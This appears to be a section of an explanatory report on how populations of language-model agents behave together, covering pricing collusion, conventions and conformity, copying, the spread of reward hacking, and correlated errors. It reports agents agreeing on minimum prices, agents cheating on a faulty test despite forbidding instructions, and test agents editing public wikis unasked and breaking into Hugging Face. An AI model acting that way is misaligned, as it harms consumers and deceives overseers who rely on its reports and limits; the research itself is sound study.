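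Agents with the first version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons are not always what drives its choices.

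In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the same two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got different results. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but few reached the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive price.

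The information available to an agent may affect prices more than the model it runs on. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied Bertrand's original market, where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. They first tested seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning, in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the pairings had settled near cost. Language-model agents kept prices high in this market when they set a price every round and saw the full record, including their rivals' prices, but their prices fell to near cost when they updated their plans only every 25 or 50 rounds, using summaries of their own results.

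Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products to find out which difference was responsible. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects. This fits the theory, because an agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot tell whether a fall in sales comes from a price cut or from weak demand. Similarly, the choices of the GPT-4o travellers on Braess's network depended on how the researchers described past rounds.

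Anthropic ran games in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In some games the agents had a private channel, and there they began colluding almost at once. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a similar division of the market among agents that chose how much of several products to supply.

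Without the channel, Anthropic's agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. A matched price suggests collusion only if it stays well above the cost of 10, because sellers competing at cost also charge the same price.

### How much carries over to real markets

The oldest objection is that learning takes too long. Calvano's programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or 19 months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but add that prices start to rise much earlier. Language models largely avoid the delay because they are already trained. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two agents settled on a high price after about 195 rounds.

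Laboratory markets are also simpler than real ones. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and, separately, when they made one seller's product better than the other's. These complications are small compared with new products, stock shortages and customers who haggle. The German study covers a real market, but its conditions are close to ideal for collusion because every station sells nearly the same thing and rivals' prices are public.

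A stronger objection is that most experiments pit an agent against a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues varied the pairings, using a small open model from DeepSeek in Calvano's market. They set each agent's patience through its instructions. The table gives the average price rise above the competitive price of $1.47 over ten runs of each pairing.

| Pairing | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
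| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents that value only the current round | about 0% |
| One patient agent, one that values only the current round | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one built on a smaller model | 21% |

Differences in patience, data or method weaken collusion considerably, but a difference in model size hardly matters. When the models differed in size, the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Real markets may not be diverse enough to weaken collusion in this way, because competitors often buy software from the same few suppliers. In Germany, margins rose only where every fuel station had adopted pricing software, which suggests that one seller without it can be enough to keep prices down.

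Mixing prompts had a weaker effect. When Fish and colleagues paired two agents with different versions of the instructions, both still priced above the competitive level. But the agent with the more aggressive instructions charged less and earned more, so its rival had an incentive to copy it.

Collusion should also be harder with more sellers. Keppo and colleagues found price rises of 36%, 11% and 3% with three, four and five patient agents, and concluded that five sellers did not sustain collusion. However, they measured all these rises against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In the same demand model the competitive price falls as sellers join:

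| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

On this measure, prices with five sellers were still well above the competitive level, although they had not settled after 1,000 rounds. In a market with three sellers, each charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three products would charge. The number of sellers evidently matters, but having four or five does not by itself ensure competitive prices.

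Finally, the instructions may contribute to the result. An agent told not to undermine profitability could reasonably take this as advice against cutting prices. This objection has some force, given the difference between the two prompts and Garra's competitive prices with the second one. But an ordinary shopkeeper might write the first prompt without a thought of collusion, and the effects of wording are hard to foresee. When Fish and colleagues added to the second prompt that early profits are better than late ones, which in theory makes collusion harder, the average price was still $1.69. Asking the model does not help either. In October 2024, a version of GPT-4 assured a user that it would not lead them into collusion.

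### When agents lower prices

The same abilities can make agents fierce competitors. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw only summaries of their own results played against four standard learning programs for 2,000 rounds. They took 71–72% of the combined profit, mostly by slightly undercutting rivals that were still trying out prices. Buyers gained from the lower prices, and the agents' owners gained too.

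This advantage came from speed and shrank against programs that could work out, from the rival's price, what every other price would have earned. One such program priced just below a language-model agent that was trying to keep prices high, and earned 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped trying, and prices fell. Any seller that keeps undercutting and does not respond to punishment can bring down a high price.

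Simple rivals can drive prices up. Bichler and colleagues had an agent compete with a program that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. From round 3, the agent matched the program's price exactly. Equal prices split the buyers between them, so the program kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there.

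### Agents that buy

Prices depend on buyers too, since a price cut pays only if it attracts customers. Human shoppers miss many cheaper offers because they do not have time to look. An agent that checked every shop would make undercutting more rewarding and bring an ordinary market closer to Bertrand's model, where the cheapest seller gets every customer.

Agents could also find better matches between customers and businesses. A caterer may be willing to make dishes that its website doesn't list, but a customer has to telephone to find out. Two agents can have that conversation for almost nothing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that researchers at Microsoft built to study such exchanges. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions and pay, and businesses' agents answer and send offers. The customers want Mexican food or a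 building contractor, and all the data are invented. Neither side knows at the start what the other wants or can supply.

The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer.

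If buying agents tend to take the first acceptable offer, this bias could undo the benefit of having them shop around. A lower price then wins few extra customers, and sellers have more reason to compete on response time than on price or quality. In the extreme case where buyers never compare prices, each seller would charge the most that buyers will pay, without any collusion.

Bansal and colleagues also found that agents were vulnerable to manipulation by sellers. A seller's agent has an incentive to make false claims, and Anthropic's experiment with lying scouts showed that some models are much worse than others at noticing when a source is unreliable. A customer who uses a weak agent may therefore get worse results than one who shops without an agent.

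Buyers' agents can collude as well. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's value. Agents whose prompt stressed that low bids mean higher profits often bid well below it, at the seller's expense. They each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents whose prompt stressed that high bids win more often.

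### Why laws about agreements miss tacit collusion

Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, but a firm that decides by itself to charge a high price usually breaks no law. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities look for communication between competitors because high prices alone are weak evidence. Competitors' prices may rise together because costs have gone up, for example. It would also be hard for a court to order a shop to ignore the prices its competitor displays.

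In one version of Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel left messages in which they agreed on minimum prices. Prosecutors seek this type of evidence, although someone would still have to decide whether the firms are responsible for an agreement they did not know about. In the other version, the agents only watched the public board and left no such evidence. Their customers could be equally badly off, but each firm could truthfully say that it had bought a pricing agent and told it to make money.

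Courts and legislatures have taken the most action where competitors share pricing software. By 2023, tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They argued that the software acted as the hub of a cartel by passing information between landlords who never spoke to one another. The US Justice Department also sued, and under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models on landlords' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. Collusion is harder to sustain when firms can't detect each other's price cuts, and data that old are of little use for detecting them.

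In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of hotels in Las Vegas, holding that their licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain trade. The hotels had not pooled confidential data through the software and were free to ignore its recommendations.

New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that draws on several owners' data. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm in any industry as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Both laws target shared tools, and neither clearly covers two firms whose separate agents learn to match each other's public prices.

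Officials have warned firms against pleading ignorance. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm can monitor its agent's prices, but it may find nothing illegal.

Some economists therefore want the law to target the pricing rule instead of the agreement. An authority can't inspect a rule in an executive's head, but it could search a program's code for a punishment strategy. This approach suits the Q-learning programs, because an authority can list all their responses. It can't do so for a language model, so it would have to test the model, for example by cutting a simulated rival's price, as Calvano and colleagues did. The result would be hard to interpret because an honest competitor also lowers its price when a rival does. A seller that is punishing a rival cuts its price more deeply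 than its own immediate profit would justify, then returns to the old high price.

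## How conventions, roles and imitation spread through a population of agents

A seller's agent can make money by matching a rival's high price. But agents also make the same choice when all the options are equally good and the only benefit comes from choosing alike, as with driving on the left or the right. A convention is a shared choice that each agent follows because the others do. Both conventions and bad habits can spread from one agent to the next without anyone deciding on them.

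### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with a simple exercise called the naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with 24 language-model agents and ten letters that served as names. Each step works like this:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
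3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Both agents add the result to their memory, which holds only their last five meetings.

The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points. They mention a co-player but no wider population, and agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group.

Matches are rare at first, but all agents eventually use the same letter because a short memory magnifies a small lead. Suppose only two letters remain in use, 60% of agents use Q, and each agent picks whichever letter most of its last five partners used. The chance that at least three of five random partners used Q is 68%, so Q's share rises to about 68%. By the same calculation, it then rises to 81%, then to 95%, and soon everyone uses Q. No agent has to know how popular Q is overall, and luck in the early meetings decides which letter gets the first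 small lead.

Language models do not follow this rule exactly, but their populations also came to agree. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter by round 15, with each agent having one or two meetings per round on average. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as populations of 24, and agents could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

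### Preferences that appear only in groups

Some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable and each agent saw them in a random order. Individual preferences explain part of this. With the full alphabet available, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did whole populations. But populations of agents running Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured particular letters, even though the individual agents showed no measurable preference among the ten letters on their first move.

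The bias came from how agents responded to experience. In a version with only the letters Q and M, an agent that matched its first partner kept its letter 99% of the time, and an agent that failed switched 97% of the time, whichever letter it had used. In the third meeting, agents began to favor M. After one history of two failed meetings, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this one gave M more matches, which made agents still more likely to choose it, and most populations settled on it.

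Giving an agent many invented histories and recording its response to each can reveal such a bias, which a test of its first move alone would miss. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did this for every possible memory, then used the recorded probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run with live models. They used pairs of words instead of letters. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Single agents of four models made almost the same first choices between "her" and "his", but populations settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

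Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a few chance early meetings can lead the agents to settle on either word. In a large group, chance averages out and the slight asymmetry in the agents' responses decides the result. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% in a small population to 100% in a large one. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with 20 agents can therefore be a poor predictor of what 2,000 will do.

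### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a population has agreed on a convention, it keeps using it unless something disturbs it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with a committed minority, agents that always used the other letter whatever their partners did. If the minority was large enough, everyone else switched.

In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. With language models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3, which was a single agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2.

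Much of this range comes from the hidden preferences described above. A letter that populations tend to choose anyway is much harder to replace than the other one. Llama 3.1 populations that started in full agreement on the less favored letter abandoned it even without any committed agents. Finding out how secure a convention is would therefore require testing that particular convention with that particular model. As Lee and colleagues point out, the agents in these populations were otherwise identical. A mixture of models might have a different tipping point.

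### Following a visible majority

In the naming game, an agent learns only what its partners chose, but many real systems show everyone's choices, such as through vote counts or download numbers. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested what ten language models do with such information.

Each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless labels, such as "k" or "z", with the group evenly split. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the others with their current labels and had to state which label it supported. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, no reward and no instruction to agree. The researchers also kept swapping the labels so that a bias toward either one could not affect the result.

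Let m be the lead of label A, meaning the number of agents that support A minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. For nearly every model, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed one formula:

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 30 agents support A and 20 support B, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses A 50% of the time if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3.

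Near an even split, agents with β = 1 choose each label in proportion to its support, so a label with 60% support gets 60% of new choices and its lead stays the same. Leads shrink and the group stays divided if β is below 1, and leads grow if it is above 1.

Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force. Even when all the others support A, an agent picks B with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about N × e^(−2β) of them will therefore be out of line at any time. The group can easily become unanimous only if this number is below about 1, which means:

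β > ½ × ln N

The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Most models' majority force also weakened as the group grew, and at some size it fell below the threshold. Beyond that size, the expected time to agreement grows exponentially, so in practice the group never agrees. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

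They also studied what happens when a group is too large to agree. They started with 150 Llama 3 agents and, whenever a group failed to agree, split it by the labels its members supported. The groups kept splitting until they were small. A group of 25 agents, for example, soon agreed completely.

More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, and every model in the study is now old, so the limit for current ones may be much higher. But choosing a label is about the easiest form of coordination. De Marzo told Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) that the study shows a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Agreement is also useful only where agents benefit from making the same choice. On a road network or a set of servers, agents that follow the majority would all crowd onto the same road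 or server.

### Groups stuck with an option their members disfavour

Real options are rarely meaningless, and models do lean towards some of them. In a later study of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias h to the formula:

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so A will probably win. But if 95% of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time, and B keeps its majority. A stronger preference for A can overturn that majority. If h is 0.5, an agent chooses A 88% of the time in an evenly split group and still 17% of the time when 95% support B, which is enough to shrink B's majority until most agents choose A.

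Both patterns appeared in groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3. When the options were renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups ended up supporting renewable energy from any starting point. When the options were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups moved to self-identification, but nearly all the groups in which 45 of the 50 agents began with biological sex classification stayed with it. According to the fitted formula, groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

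The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. For the gender pair, 35 such agents shifted a group of 50, and the group did not shift back after they were gone. For the energy pair, even 225 had only a temporary effect. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents could shift a group this way, but 35 is a large number relative to a group of 50. They also call a group misaligned if it ends up in a different position from the one it would have reached from an even start. Such an outcome need not be harmful, but it means the group's position no longer reflects what its members would otherwise choose.

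### Copying on a public wiki

In a laboratory, the researcher decides what each agent sees. An episode in 2026 left a record of what agents copied when nobody was controlling this. Between 24 May and 22 June, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis. They began leaving questions and answers there for one another, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. (In July, agents from the same testing system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

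In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used the wiki's complete public edit history to reconstruct what each agent could see before it wrote. They focused on 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test questions. Most were active for only an hour or two, and no agent remembered anything from earlier tests.

The agents copied what they saw in proportion to how often it appeared. A page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits received about a fifth of the newcomers who joined an existing page. If "Scout" appeared in two of the last ten names, roughly two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. Some pages used "R4" for the fourth question and others used "#4", and new arrivals mostly used the form already on the page. Across 17 such choices of wording, when the usual form on the page differed from the usual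 form in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

Agents copying each other's wording explains why the wording differed from page to page. Copies of one model might well write alike without any contact, but that would not explain the differences between pages. A simulation in which agents picked a page from the recent edits and then mostly copied its wording produced a similar pattern. However, the logs record only what an agent could have read, so they can't confirm that it read the text it appears to have copied.

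Copying helped the agents because it gave them a common vocabulary and drew them to the same few pages, where they could find answers. It also gave great influence to whoever wrote first. Recent activity on a page attracted newcomers much more than the number of agents that had already used it did, and the quality of a page had no effect in the simulation.

Imitation works better if agents copy those who are doing well. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in a search game. The agents copied their neighbours more often than people did, but the correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard search algorithms. The language-model agents seem to have copied where others were looking without much regard for what those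 others had found.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can copy rule-breaking as readily as they copy phrasing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test and required agents to report a problem they could not solve. Most agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

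When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, 33% cheated, even though there were no earlier submissions to read. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it.

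In later rounds, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheating accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A single example raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

Agents could take the example as permission or as instructions, and there is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was the same, so approval clearly mattered. But disapproval did not stop the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown a cheat still cheated. Correct code could not pass the faulty test, and even a rejected cheat showed agents how to pass it.

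To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of the other agents that cheated reached 30% within four rounds. Across all the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This comparison may overstate the neighbours' influence, because an agent and its neighbours could all be cheating in response to the same tempting problem. The experiments in which Vaid changed only what an agent saw are better evidence that cheating spreads from agent to agent.

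Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. If the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The habit did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. When the agents in the large networks received a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

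Not every model copied the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for Anthropic's other models, since Vaid tested only one and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Facts that nobody passes on

Cheats spread easily, but a fact that only one agent knows may not spread at all. Psychologists test for this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has point to a wrong answer and each member also holds a private fact that helps correct it. In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents must choose a place of refuge.

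All four agents know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river level is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway.

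On three such tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 1% of the time before discussion and 23% after it, compared with 73% for agents that had all the facts from the start. People were right 13% of the time before discussion and 39% after it, compared with 60% for those who had all the facts from the start. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 81%.

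In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, described earlier, most models succeeded only 17–36% of the time, close to the 31% that four voters tossing coins would achieve. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded 85% of the time, so the failure is not inevitable.

Li and colleagues traced the failure to agents not sharing information, rather than to how they weighed it. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 4% of the time. When the researchers made each agent's first message include everything it knew, accuracy rose to 93%. Instructing the agents to share everything was less effective, with 47% accuracy on the three original tasks, and some groups agreed on a favourite before the decisive facts came up. Discussion also helped larger groups less. The gain was 35 percentage points for three agents and less than one point for seven, although the tasks differed.

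A short procedure restored much of the lost accuracy. For two rounds, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 80%, and two Gemini models improved almost as much. Appointing one dissenter in a group of four was less reliable. This doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original tasks but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

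Most of the 65 tasks came from a program that kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed without them. The scores therefore don't show how often teams go wrong in ordinary work, where the facts that everyone knows may well point to the right answer. Discussion can also help. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, reports on more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements. Talking made the groups more accurate on the mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer had the most influence. A sound proof can persuade others as soon as someone presents it, but a private fact has no effect until its holder mentions it.

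### Dividing up the work

Imitation makes agents more alike, but a population can benefit when its members do different things. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, the 45 agents took on specialised roles that nobody had assigned. They coordinated on a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new.

In the core directories, where the separate agents had to search, the swarm found only about as many flaws per token as they did. The better argument for the swarm is that it found different flaws. The swarm found 266 and the separate agents found 21, but only 12 appeared on both lists, so a company that could afford both methods would have reason to use both.

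The forum's contribution is unclear. The swarm's agents could talk to one another, but they could also search wherever they liked, and that freedom alone might have led them to easier targets. Testing separate agents with the same freedom but no forum would have shown how much the forum added. The work was also unusually easy to divide, since an agent that missed a flaw did not disrupt the other agents' searches.

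Roles can also emerge through payment. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes an artificial marketplace in which agents bid for the chance to act on a shared problem and gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time, the agents developed specialised roles. An agent that merely repeats what others have done should earn little in such a market, which gives it a reason to do something else.

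## Identical agents, correlated mistakes and chain reactions

Agents can behave alike without copying one another or communicating. A language-model agent's choices depend on its model, the software around it and the text it has received so far (its context). When all three are similar, agents tend to make similar choices, even when they have countless options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents built on one model came online at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

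Letting agents communicate does not necessarily make them more varied. Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. Although the agents could talk to one another, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own code, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents that all defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could communicate too, so that case is weaker evidence that a shared model alone is enough to make agents act alike.

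Duplicate names are easy to fix, but the same tendency is dangerous if all the agents take the same risk or seek the same resource. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, because agents with different principals will have different contexts and not all run on one company's models. Still, a single piece of news or a faulty software update can put thousands of agents in the same position at once.

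### What correlation does to the number of failures

Suppose that N agents do similar work and that each has a probability p of failing on any given day. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. Each agent's failure has a variance of p(1−p), and each pair of agents has a covariance of ρp(1−p). Averaging over all the agents gives the variance of the share that fail:

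variance = p(1−p)[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

With 1,000 agents and p = 5%, an average of 50 agents fail each day, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day departs from that average. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, or 7 agents, so between 36 and 64 agents fail on about 95% of days. If ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, or 120 agents. Adding agents shrinks only the part of the formula that is divided by N. With a million agents, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.02 points if failures were independent but would stay at about 12 points if ρ were 0.3.

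The formula does not determine how bad the worst days are, because different patterns of failure can have the same p and ρ. For example, two patterns both have p = 5% and ρ = 0.3. In the first, all 1,000 agents succeed or fail together on 30% of days and fail independently on the rest, so all of them fail on 1.5% of days, which is five or six days a year. In the second, on about 15% of days each agent independently has a 33.5% chance of failing, and on other days none fails. Bad days are more frequent in the second pattern, but about two-thirds of the agents keep working on those days.

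### How far different models' errors overlap

Running agents on several models should reduce the correlation but not eliminate it, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones.

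Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The variance formula, rearranged, gives the number of independent models that would be as informative as a correlated group:

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

For these nine models it is about 2.2, and adding more models at this correlation could not raise it above 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable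 readings of ambiguous sentences.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, which leave less room for interpretation. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. As in the two patterns above, pairwise correlations were not enough to predict how often all the models would fail together. Voting on or selecting from the models' answers cannot solve a problem that all of them get wrong.

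Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined whether one model can catch another's mistakes. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their correlation is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from the same family, both accept 4.2% of false claims. If it is 0.26, the average for pairs from different families, both accept 3.3%. But if the correlation stays at 0.36 and the second model accepts only 5% of false claims, both accept 2.9%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared mistakes more than one from a different family. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing across families made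 almost no difference. Joint acceptance of false claims was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one method of reading the verdicts, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another.

Mixing models helps most when they are about equally good. Chen found that, in this case, using different models worked better than repeatedly asking one. In a pool of 15 models, always picking the right one for each question would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. But the automatic selectors Chen tried gained almost nothing, because it was hard to tell from a question which model would answer it correctly.

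For a large population of agents, the benefit is modest. In the example with 1,000 agents, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the standard deviation from 13 to 11 percentage points. The measured correlations come from tests in which every model answers the same questions. Agents working on unrelated tasks should fail more independently until an event affects them all.

Because agreement between similar models is weak evidence that they are right, the Gradient Institute recommends adding different kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules. It also suggests treating unanimous answers to an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both must be wrong about one of the statements. Depending on the dataset, this test exposed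 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It cannot expose errors when both models consistently have the facts backwards.

### Errors that pass along a chain

Mistakes can also accumulate when one agent's output becomes another's input. If each agent in a chain preserves 95% of the facts it receives, about 66% remain after eight agents.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, with each rewrite losing about 6% of the answers that were still correct. Both models are now very old. Because GPT-3.5 also answered the questions, some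 of the decline may come from its difficulty reading jokey text that still contained the facts.

Newer models also lose information, though more slowly in the best cases. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields. Each edit came with an instruction to reverse it, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it again, so a perfect model would have restored the original. Every edit took place in a fresh session, much as if a different agent had received the file. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, but 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing in Python code.

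Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% after the first pair of edits and 73.1% after ten pairs. Losing the same proportion with each pair would have left it at 55%. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT-5 ended at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

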